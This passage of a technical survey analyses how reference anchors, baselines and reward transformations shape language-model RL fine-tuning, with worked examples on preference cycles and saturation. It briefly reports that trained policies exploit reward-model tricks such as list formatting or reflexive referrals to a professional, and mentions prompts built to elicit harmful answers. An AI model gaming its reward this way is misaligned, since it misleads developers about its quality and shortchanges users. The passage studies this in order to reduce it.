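A strong anchor could therefore train a policy to guess where a weak anchor would train it to hedge. This is a deduction, not a training result, and it assumes that the policy can't distinguish its correct dates from its incorrect ones. A policy that could would give the date when it was correct and the decade otherwise, regardless of the anchor.

The choice of function matters as much as the choice of anchor. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the logistic function, $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{anchor}})$, whose slope keeps falling as the score rises. A gamble can therefore never earn more on average than a sure answer with the same mean score. With the anchor at 3, the cautious habit still earns more than the bold one, at −2.13 compared with −2.69.

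### Trading reward against a penalty

A KL penalty makes the size of each reward matter, because the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the anchor 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and raw scores as rewards, the best policy multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by ten. With the log-logistic reward, it multiplies that ratio by 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish reliably between two responses this good, so the smaller factor seems safer.

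Adding up several rewards has a similar effect. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness and harmlessness anchors 90% of the time each, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time, respectively. Their raw scores have equal sums, but adding the log-logistic rewards favours the first response by a factor of 1.8, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. A response that often fails on one quality therefore can't fully make up for it on the other.

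Wang and colleagues found that models trained on the log-logistic reward did better than models trained on raw scores at every distance they tried from the starting model, according to two separate model judges. For helpfulness, they set the anchor at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the anchor. Models trained on the log-logistic reward gave fewer very low-scoring and very high-scoring responses, and relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional.

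The ablation fits the theory well. Subtracting the anchor score alone did nothing, and the log-logistic function with an anchor score of 0 for every prompt did worse than raw scores. The function and a sensible anchor were useful only together.

The method did not work as well when Fu and colleagues tested it. The resulting policy won 47.6% of length-corrected comparisons with its starting model. Their own logistic reward did much better, but part of its lead may have little to do with the target. The algorithm in their main experiment also trains a critic, a network that predicts future rewards, and very large rewards make the critic harder to train. The lead was smaller under GRPO, the standard method built on group-relative advantages, which has no critic. A Llama model trained with GRPO reached a win rate of about 0.62 with the logistic reward and 0.52 with raw scores, while a Qwen model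 did slightly better with raw scores (0.84 against 0.81).

### Ranks instead of scores

A more drastic step is to replace each response's score with its quantile reward, which is the share of several anchor responses that score no higher than it does. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that this reward stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the reward model's scores, so it doesn't change if the reward model exaggerates the gaps between good answers. The drawback is that a response far better than every anchor gets the same reward as one that barely beats them all.

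Quantile rewards also affect risk, but here the anchors determine the shape of the curve. A one-point gain in quality raises the reward most where the anchors' scores are closest together. Suppose eight anchors score between −1 and 3. If six score below 1, the cautious habit earns 0.75 and the bold one 0.40. If only two do, the cautious habit earns 0.25 and the bold one still earns 0.40.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) samples the anchors from the reference model and trains with a KL penalty. The resulting target is close to a best-of-N policy, which writes $N = 1/\beta + 1$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $\beta = 0.1$, N is 11. If scores vary continuously, the optimal policy's responses are on average at the 90th percentile of the reference model's responses, compared with the 92nd for the best of 11. These percentiles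 stay the same however much the reference model's responses differ in quality, whereas with raw scores the target would depend on that spread.

The method uses ranks to avoid an impractical estimate. It fits the policy directly to the formula for the optimum, which includes an average over all possible responses. With raw scores that follow a normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate of this average would take about $10^{40}$ samples. The reference model's quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average has a known value.

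A Llama model trained with the new method reached a length-corrected win rate of 50.6% on a public chat benchmark, compared with 46.3% to 49.2% for three rival methods. With Mistral, the new method performed about as well as the best rival. The whole training method differed in each comparison, so these results don't isolate the effect of using ranks.

A more direct test varied the number of anchors. More anchors steadily improved the result when the policy learned from the reference model's own responses, but one to three were enough when it learned from a stronger model's responses, probably because most of those beat nearly every anchor. The Llama result above used only one anchor per prompt, so the quantile reward depended only on whether a response beat that anchor.

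Matrenok and colleagues also prove that, if $\beta$ is small enough, many increasing transformations of the quantile reward lead to the same optimum. But taking the logarithm of the quantile reward made results slightly worse in preliminary tests. Real training stops short of the optimum, so a transformation can still affect the final policy by changing how the policy learns.

### Giving some prompts more weight

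Developers can also multiply rewards by a positive factor that differs between prompts, for example by dividing each score by the average score on that prompt. For a single prompt with no KL penalty, this does not change the target. With the penalty, doubling a prompt's rewards has the same effect on its target as halving $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model on that prompt.

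The factor also affects which prompts training prioritises when prompts share parameters, as they do in any language model. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) analyses this for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p(x)$ be the policy's chance of answering prompt $x$ correctly. Training on plain rewards maximises the average of $p(x)$. Several popular methods, including dividing by the group's standard deviation, instead maximise the average of $h(p(x))$, where $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the rescaling.

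*ANCORA* (2026) subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by it, which makes $h$ close to a logarithm. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the success gets a weight of 7 and each failure −1. If seven succeed, each success gets 1/7. Suppose training can either raise the success rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 10% or raise it on an easy prompt from 60% to 80%. The easy prompt gives the larger gain under the plain average (0.20 against 0.05), but the hard one does under the logarithm (0.69 against 0.29).

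Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any $h$ to the plain average. A flexible enough model would learn to answer every prompt correctly whichever one was used, and they consider the effects on a real model hard to predict. Some evidence suggests that the choice matters in practice. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that unequal weights can improve training, particularly when it starts from scratch.

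### When the samples are old

The proof that subtracting a reference is harmless assumes that the current policy generated the responses. Developers often train on responses from an earlier version instead, because generating and scoring new ones is slow. In this off-policy training, subtracting a reference can change what the policy is trained towards.

The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over another policy's responses is generally not zero and points towards imitating that policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that subtracting a baseline $c$ adds $c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$ to the objective being maximised, where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the samples. Raising the baseline therefore pushes $\pi$ away from $\mu$, while lowering it pulls $\pi$ back. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes this pull as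 imitation of an older version of the policy.

Take the responses that score 10 and 8 again. The stored samples contain equal numbers of each, but the current policy already picks A 90% of the time. Now $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. With no baseline, the average update is

$$0.5 \times 10 \times 0.1 - 0.5 \times 8 \times 0.9 = -3.1$$

so training makes the better response less likely. With a baseline of 9, the average update is +0.5. If training continues on the same samples, the policy ends up picking A 56% of the time with no baseline, 75% with a baseline of 7, and always with a baseline of 9. With fresh samples, it would learn to always pick A in all three cases.

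A high baseline is risky when there are more responses to choose from, although it looks best here. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) proves that the threshold is the old policy's average score. If the baseline is below that average, the final policy is at least as good as the old one and usually still produces several different responses. If the baseline is at or above it, the policy typically collapses onto a single response, which may not be the best one.

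Suppose the old policy gives an answer with a reward of 0.7 in 60% of cases, one with a reward of 1.0 in 10%, and one with a reward of 0.2 in 30%, for an average of 0.58. With a baseline of 0.58, the policy collapses onto the 0.7 answer, because the amount by which its reward exceeds the baseline, multiplied by its frequency, is the largest. With a baseline of 0.2, the best answer's share rises from 10% to 21%, and it can keep rising if the developer collects new samples and repeats the process.

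Arnal and colleagues found the same threshold in language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and a reward of 1 or −1, and updated the sampling policy only every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group's mean as the baseline collapsed. Runs with the baseline set 0.1 lower were more stable. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a modest advantage for the lowered baseline in a separate experiment. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests, against 46.4% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on three of them.

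*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) recommends the group's mean as the baseline for old samples, but it also includes a KL penalty, which is absent in the setup that collapses. At the optimum under this penalty, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response. Subtracting the group's mean of that quantity leaves exactly zero for each response, so the policy stays at the optimum no matter which policy generated the samples.

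Within the class of methods that Cao and colleagues study, the only alternative is to weight each stored response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. That corrects the average update with any baseline, but the weights for long responses vary so much that the method is impractical. They also find that a baseline slightly below the group's mean keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover, which protects it from overrating ones it has rarely seen.

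If a developer subtracts an anchor's score from the scores of samples drawn from an older version of the policy, and makes no further correction, the anchor's strength affects what the policy is trained towards. A weak anchor keeps the policy near the older version, while an anchor that scores above the older version's average risks a collapse. Subtracting the group's mean afterwards removes the anchor's influence, but without a KL penalty it also puts the baseline at the older version's average, which is the threshold for that risk.

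### Effects on target and speed

| Operation | Effect on the target | Effect on learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a number that depends only on the prompt, with fresh samples | None, with or without a KL penalty | Faster if the number is near the policy's average score, slower if it is far away |
| Subtract the same number, with old samples and no correction | A low number favours imitating the old policy; one at or above the old policy's average score risks collapse | A very low number makes progress slow |
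| Logistic function of the score difference | Can favour steady answers when the anchor is weak and gambles when it is strong; changes trade-offs with a penalty | Fastest when scores are near the anchor's |
| Logarithm of the logistic function | Never favours a gamble over a sure answer with the same mean score; changes trade-offs with a penalty | Slow once scores are well above the anchor's |
| Rank among anchor scores | Only the share of anchors beaten counts; close to best-of-N under a KL penalty | Avoids noise from extreme scores, but a few anchors give only a coarse signal |
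| Multiply by a positive factor that depends on the prompt | Changes priorities between prompts and the effective strength of a KL penalty | Larger updates on prompts with a large factor |

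## How the anchor can decide the winner when preferences conflict

If every response has a fixed score, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the response most likely to beat one anchor is also the most likely to beat any other anchor. But when preferences don't fit on a single scale, the developer's choice of anchor may determine which response wins.

### A cycle of three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. A judge who tends to prefer the answer that is better on more of these qualities will favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, say 70% of the time in each case. These preferences are intransitive, and no set of scores can reproduce them, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

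With B as the anchor, A wins 70% of comparisons, B ties with itself at 50%, and C wins 30%, so training favours A. With C as the anchor it favours B, and with A as the anchor it favours C. If the developer draws the anchor at random from all three, each answer wins 50% on average and the reward favours none of them. A small imbalance in the draw makes the reward favour one answer again. If B is the anchor half the time and A and C are each the anchor a quarter of the time, the win rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C.

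Preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. If three raters each care only about a different one of the qualities, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this kind.

They also give an example in which every answer has a fixed quality and the judge always picks the better answer. One policy gives answers of quality 2, 4 or 9 at random, a second gives 1, 6 or 8, and a third gives 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but the first beats the second in five of nine pairings, the second beats the third in five of nine, and the third beats the first in five of nine. So policies whose answers vary in quality may not fit on one scale, even when the individual answers do.

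### Divided raters

The anchor can also decide the winner when there is no cycle. Suppose people ask for an explanation, and the candidates are a paragraph (X), a page (Y) and a ten-page report (Z). Sixty percent of the raters like short answers and rank X over Y over Z. The other 40% want some detail and rank Y over Z over X. The table shows how often each response beats each anchor, counting a response compared with itself as 50%.

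| Anchor | X (paragraph) | Y (page) | Z (report) | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 40% | 40% | X |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 0% | X |
| Z | 60% | 100% | 50% | Y |
| Equal mix of all three | 57% | 63% | 30% | Y |

A majority prefers X to either alternative, but when Z is the anchor, the best response is Y, which beats Z in every comparison. If the developer draws anchors from a mix, Y is the best response whenever Z makes up more than 20% of the mix, however the rest is divided between X and Y. Z can therefore determine whether the policy learns to write X or Y, even though almost nobody wants Z.

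We can't tell from the comparisons alone which of the two is better for people. Perhaps the 60% would be nearly as happy with a page (a benefit of 0.9 instead of 1), while a paragraph is useless to the 40% (0 instead of 1). Then Y gives an average benefit of 0.94 and X only 0.60. But if a page is nearly useless to the 60% (0.1) and a paragraph is fine for the 40% (0.8), X gives 0.92 and Y 0.46. Raters would make the same choices in both cases.

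### The pool behind a reward model

A reward model gives each response one score, so once it is trained, changing the anchor response can't produce this kind of reversal. But by then the comparison data have already determined the ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others in the pool.

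Their proof assumes unlimited data, a free score for each response, and pairs drawn uniformly. Halpern and colleagues give a version in which some responses appear more often than others, so that they count for more in the average. Training raises a response's score if it wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if it wins less often. It settles when

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

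where $z$ is a response drawn from the pool and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. The left side is the predicted average win rate, which rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the highest actual win rate gets the highest score.

If raters see the three pairs of explanations equally often, Y wins 70% of its comparisons, X 60% and Z 20%. The reward model therefore scores Y highest. It predicts that 58% of raters will prefer Y to X, but only 40% do.

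Changing the pool can change this result. Suppose the pool contains five paragraphs, four pages and one report, and that raters care only about length. Reports make up 10% of the pool, so X wins. Adding two lightly reworded copies of the report raises that share to 25%, so Y wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. This could happen in practice because a model that answers the same prompt many times tends to produce many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The correction requires the developer to decide how similar two responses must be to count as close.

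The pool can also shift during training. If the policy stops writing reports and the developer collects new comparisons among the policy's current outputs, Z drops out and the next reward model favours X. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that if preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses it was trained on.

Raters can exploit the Borda count too. If the 60% who like paragraphs falsely claim to prefer reports to pages, Y's average win rate falls from 70% to 40%, and X wins with 60%.

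These are deductions about an ideal reward model. A real one uses the same parameters for every response, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

### Beating a fixed set of opponents

A developer can also skip the single scale and reward the win rate directly. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out this objective:

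$$\max_\pi \; P(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$\mu$ is the distribution that opponents are drawn from, $P(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the policy's win rate against them, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. As with other rewards under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights the reference model's responses exponentially, here in proportion to $e^{w/\beta}$ for a response with win rate $w$. In the earlier cycle, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the best policy answers A 87% of the time if the opponent is always B. If the opponents are an equal mix of the answers, the best policy is the same as the reference model.

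Standard training with a reward model is a special case. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the reward is the log-odds of winning and the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the average reward equals the response's score minus the opponents' average score. The opponents' average is the same for every response, so $\mu$ has no effect on the target. If the formula doesn't hold, $\mu$ generally does affect the target.

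They prefer the plain win rate for a different reason. Log-odds are infinite for a response that always wins, so no KL penalty, however strong, can stop the policy from reducing the losing response's probability to zero. With only a few comparisons per pair, one response can easily win them all by chance. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty still limits the policy. Their method learns from stored pairs of responses, so $\mu$ is whatever model or person wrote them. A developer who downloads a preference dataset is therefore also choosing which responses the win rate is measured against.

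### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues avoid choosing a fixed opponent. They look for the policy whose worst result against any other policy is as good as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player picks a policy and wants its responses to win. At this equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone, and no policy beats the solution more than half the time.

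In the cycle, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time, and it changes smoothly as the preferences change. If A beat B 71% of the time instead of 70%, the Nash policy would move only to 33% A, 33% B and 34% C. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each pair would rank A highest, and a policy trained on that reward without a KL penalty would always answer A.

With the divided raters, X beats both alternatives, so the Nash policy always writes a paragraph, even though 40% of raters like that option least. The Borda count picks the page, which no rater ranks last. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count generally favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones and, according to its critics, bland responses over distinctive ones.

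Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues that supports the Nash policy. The proof defines loss as the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that the policy delivers. If raters nearly always choose what benefits them more, the Nash policy's worst-case loss is at most about half the Borda winner's. No method that gets one comparison per rater can guarantee much better. But this result concerns worst cases, and in the first set of benefits above, the Borda winner gives people considerably more than the Nash policy.

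Munos and colleagues also ran one of the few training experiments in which only the opponent changed. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, all starting from the same supervised model, with the same KL penalty and number of steps. The reward came from a preference model, which takes two summaries and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. One policy always faced the supervised model, another faced its own current version, and others faced blends of the two. PaLM 2, a much larger model, then compared the trained policies.

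The policy trained only to beat the supervised model beat it in 94.3% of comparisons. The policy trained against itself beat the supervised model in 98.3% of comparisons and beat the first policy in 79%. The best policy was trained against a mixture of opponents, mostly its own current version.

Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy trained against a fixed opponent may have overfitted to it. That seems doubtful, because this policy also did worse than self-play on the objective it was trained to maximise (0.933 against 0.981). It may have learned less because most of its summaries soon beat the supervised model. There is also little sign of a cycle, since one policy beat all the others and the policy with the fixed opponent lost to every other trained policy. The experiment is good evidence that the opponent matters in training, but conflicting preferences are probably not the reason.

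Later work connects the two objectives. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports a result by Calandriello and colleagues (2024) that the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues amounts to searching for a Nash equilibrium through self-play if it uses fresh comparisons instead of stored ones. With fresh comparisons, the comparison distribution changes as the policy changes.

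When preferences form a cycle, self-play can fail to settle because the best reply keeps changing. If the policy mostly answers A, the best reply is C, then B, then A again. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability, but finds that it may be unstable. The paper adds a stabilising step and tests the resulting method on language models.

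### How often model judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often the preferences of two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, formed cycles. The judges compared answers from 20 models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, and saw each pair in both orders. In four selected trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and the rate was highest in the trio whose models were closest in quality. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21% to 23% in every trio, close to the 25% expected from a judge that flipped a coin for each pair.

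Much of this came from the order in which the answers were presented. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one of the three verdicts in over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles when order affected none of its verdicts.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all instructions, but the rankings still depended on the choice of opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked the models by win rate 20 times, using each model in turn as the opponent, or anchor. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Requiring identical positions is a strict test, because two nearly equal models can swap places by chance. Still, comparing rankings shows more directly than counting cycles whether the order changes with the anchor.

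Other studies find a similar range. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, the cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) also links complex and subjective tasks to more cycles.

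The lowest cycle rates come from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), which discarded every verdict that changed when the summaries swapped places. At most 1.7% of the remaining trios contained a cycle. Some of the samples were small, and discarding the inconsistent verdicts probably removed many close calls, where cycles are most likely.

### Is one scale good enough?

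A single reward scale arguably fits most preference data. When Munos and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model of the same size on the same summaries, the reward model matched human choices 76% of the time and the preference model 78%. A policy trained on the reward model also did about as well as one trained by self-play, winning 51% of their comparisons. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several orderings predict models' preferences better than one.

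A small gap in accuracy is only mildly reassuring, though. In the earlier example of divided raters, if each pair is shown equally often, the Borda ranking (Y, X, Z) agrees with 67% of individual choices, and the best possible predictor agrees with 73%. Using a single scale lowers accuracy by less than seven percentage points, but it changes the winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found something similar in a real dataset, in which raters had labelled half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves was right about helpfulness 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the helpfulness half alone. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, the reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, the combined model 25.1%, and the model trained only on helpfulness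 52.4%. They did not train policies on these reward models.

Their method can help detect such conflicts. It predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, and estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

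The most direct test would be to have many raters compare the same responses with several anchors, showing each pair in both orders, and check whether the ranking of the responses changes by more than chance. Repeating some comparisons would show how much the verdicts vary from noise alone. A useful measure for model judges, from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking.

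Asking each rater more than one question would also help. If 40% of raters choose Y over X, they may be a group with different tastes, or all raters may share the same preferences and each have a 40% chance of choosing Y. Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but that two comparisons can, under fairly mild assumptions. In the example, 40% of raters prefer Y to X and 40% prefer Z to X. If these are the same people, 40% will choose both Y and Z over X. If all raters share the same preferences and make each choice independently, only 16% will.

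## Anchor strength and whether it creates a ceiling

A policy learns very little from an anchor that it always beats or never beats, even if the judge is accurate and all raters share the same preferences. This problem, called saturation, raises the question of whether a policy can become much better than its anchor.

### How the signal fades

Under the logistic reward, a small gain in score raises the reward by $p(1-p)$ times that gain, where $p$ is the response's probability of beating the anchor. This slope is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The same small gain therefore raises the reward about 25 times as much for a response that wins half the time as for one that wins 99% of the time. The slope of the log-logistic reward is $1-p$, so it stays high for responses that usually lose and is small only for those that usually win.

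With win-or-lose rewards, some prompts provide no signal. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), which uses groups of eight, notes that a group contributes nothing to the advantage if all its rewards are the same. If each response wins independently with probability $p$, all eight rewards are the same with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

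| Chance of beating the anchor | Slope of logistic reward | Slope of log-logistic reward | Groups of eight that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% |

At a win rate of 99%, only about one group in 13 gives the policy any training signal. An average win rate can also understate the problem. If a policy wins 80% of the time on half its prompts and always wins on the other half, its average is 90%, but all the responses get the same result in 58% of groups, compared with 43% if it won 90% of the time on every prompt.

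None of this holds the policy at the anchor's level, as a reward for resembling the anchor might, because a better response still wins at least as often as a worse one. But above the anchor, the reward provides less information about which of two winning responses is better. In a group with seven wins and one loss, the losing response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each winner gets +0.38, whether it won narrowly or by a wide margin. Training therefore mostly removes the policy's occasional failures.

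A KL penalty can turn this loss of signal into a real limit. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reward is the probability of winning. Relative to the reference model, the best policy scales up the probability of a response that wins 99% of the time by 134 times as much as that of a response that wins half the time. For a response that always wins, the scaling is only 1.11 times larger than for the one that wins 99% of the time. When every response in a group gets the same reward, only the penalty moves the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model.

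Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation in which the average reward during GRPO training should rise at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. For win-or-lose rewards in groups of eight, that standard deviation averages 0.46 at a win rate of 50%, 0.21 at 90% and 0.026 at 99%. By this equation, a policy that wins 90% of the time should improve less than half as fast as one that wins 50%, and a policy that wins 99% should improve about one-eighteenth as fast.

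The company fitted the equation's one constant on a single training run, then used the equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on how well the starting model could do in several attempts. The rewards were of many kinds, so the result supports the general arithmetic of saturation but doesn't show how a particular anchor behaves.

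Reflection AI also selected prompts to avoid saturation. To train the model to admit when it didn't know a fact, the team scored 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions on which all 16 got the same reward. It then divided the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each.

### Training against weak and strong references

The most direct evidence on anchor strength comes from *Writing-RL*, which trains models to write long texts. Qwen-Plus, a commercial model, compares each text with a reference and gives a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In one experiment, *Writing-RL* trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against four fixed sets of references and measured the results on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. The policy scored 83.71 before training.

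| Source of the references | Score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 86.80 | +3.09 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
| Best available text for each prompt | 82.51 | −1.20 |

The paper concludes that weak references let the policy win so easily that it stops improving, while very strong ones make wins too rare early in training. But these scores support only the claim about very strong references. References from the policy itself produced 94% of the improvement that references from Qwen-Plus did. The 0.18-point gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.23 across three evaluations of the Qwen-Plus version. Repeating the training as well would probably have shown even more variation.

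Weak references might still cause a problem in longer training, since the models in this study trained for only about 400 steps.

The best-available set clearly did harm, plausibly because wins were rare. But the set was also unusual because it drew on several models, using the text that a grading model scored highest for each prompt. The grader may have overrated some of those texts, and the mixture of styles could have made the reward less consistent.

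The result with Qwen-Plus is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at the anchor's level. Qwen-Plus scores 77.62 on WritingBench, and the policy was six points ahead of it before training and nine points ahead afterward.

This comparison somewhat overstates the policy's strength, because the policy had already learned from WritingBench's training set, and Qwen-Plus does better than the starting policy on the study's two other benchmarks. Qwen-Plus was also the judge, and model judges often favour their own writing. The policy's text always came second, which also put it at a disadvantage. The anchor was therefore probably harder to beat in training than its benchmark score suggests, so saturation would have happened later.

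*Writing-RL*'s proposed remedy is to strengthen the reference as the policy improves. Each prompt has a list of references in order of quality, starting with a text from the initial policy. A prompt moves to the next reference when the policy beats the current one, and stays where it is after a tie or a loss. The policy can therefore face a strong reference on one prompt and a weak one on another. Because a single win is enough to move a prompt up and prompts never move back down, a lucky verdict can promote a prompt too early.

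With this schedule, the policy's average on three benchmarks rose from 82.17 to 84.49 (standard deviation 0.37). It reached 83.41 (0.23) with no schedule and 83.83 (0.54) with a simpler one that split the data into two levels of difficulty in advance. The advantage over no schedule is fairly clear, but the advantage over the simpler schedule may be noise.

On WritingBench alone, the policy trained with the schedule scored 87.23, only 0.25 points more than the policy trained on fixed Qwen-Plus references in the other experiment. A fixed anchor of suitable strength may therefore provide most of the benefit.

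When the researchers replaced Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average was 84.30, so the gains don't depend on Qwen-Plus judging its own texts. Training the policy to beat the references also worked better than training it to imitate high-quality references from the same data, which gave an average of 82.00, slightly lower than before training.

### Opponents from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters

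In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of opponents. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 if it beat the opponent's response and 0 otherwise. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after 500 steps. The last column adjusts for response length, because judges tend to favour long responses.

| Opponent in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
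|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 48.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 51.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 47.8% | 31.9% |

Most of the difference between anchors in the middle column disappears once length is taken into account, so it is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks. In that column, training against the smallest model added only four percentage points, while training against the others added 13 to 18. On the length-controlled measure, the policy trained against the smallest model was ahead of the other four after 100 and 300 steps, and about level with the best of them after 500.

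A rule against padding may explain the discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues set a response's reward to zero if it was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's. If the smallest model wrote short responses, the policy had to keep its own fairly short, which would have lowered its ordinary win rate even if it had learned just as much. The experiment changed both the anchor's strength and how long the policy's responses could be without losing their reward, so it can't separate the two effects.

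It does show that a policy can improve by training against a much weaker model. Training against the smallest opponent, which had about a fifth as many parameters as the policy, raised both win rates. The researchers also tried a method that favours opponents close to the policy's current strength. It reached an ordinary win rate of 51.2%, matching the best fixed opponent, and a length-controlled win rate of 38.0%, higher than any fixed opponent in the table. They give no margins of error, so small differences between opponents may not mean much.

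### When the policy nearly always loses

If the anchor is far better than anything the policy can write, nearly every response loses, and the policy again learns almost nothing from win-or-lose rewards. A graded comparison can avoid this. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used one to train models that search the web and write research reports.

For each open-ended task, another model writes a reference report. A judge sees this report beside the policy's and scores each one from 0 to 10 on a list of criteria. A weighted average gives each report an overall score $J$ between 0 and 1, and the comparison score is

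$$\frac{J_{\text{policy}}}{J_{\text{policy}} + J_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose the reference scores 0.8 and two of the policy's reports score 0.4 and 0.6. A win-or-lose reward would give both reports nothing, but their comparison scores are 0.33 and 0.43. Xie and colleagues then convert these scores into a few reward levels, which discards some detail but can still distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one.

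So a policy can still get a useful signal from a strong anchor if the reward depends on how badly a response lost. The log-logistic reward has the same advantage, since its slope is 0.99 for a response that wins only 1% of the time. The ordinary logistic reward has a slope of 0.01 at that win rate, and with a strong anchor it can also favour gambles over safe answers that have a higher average score.

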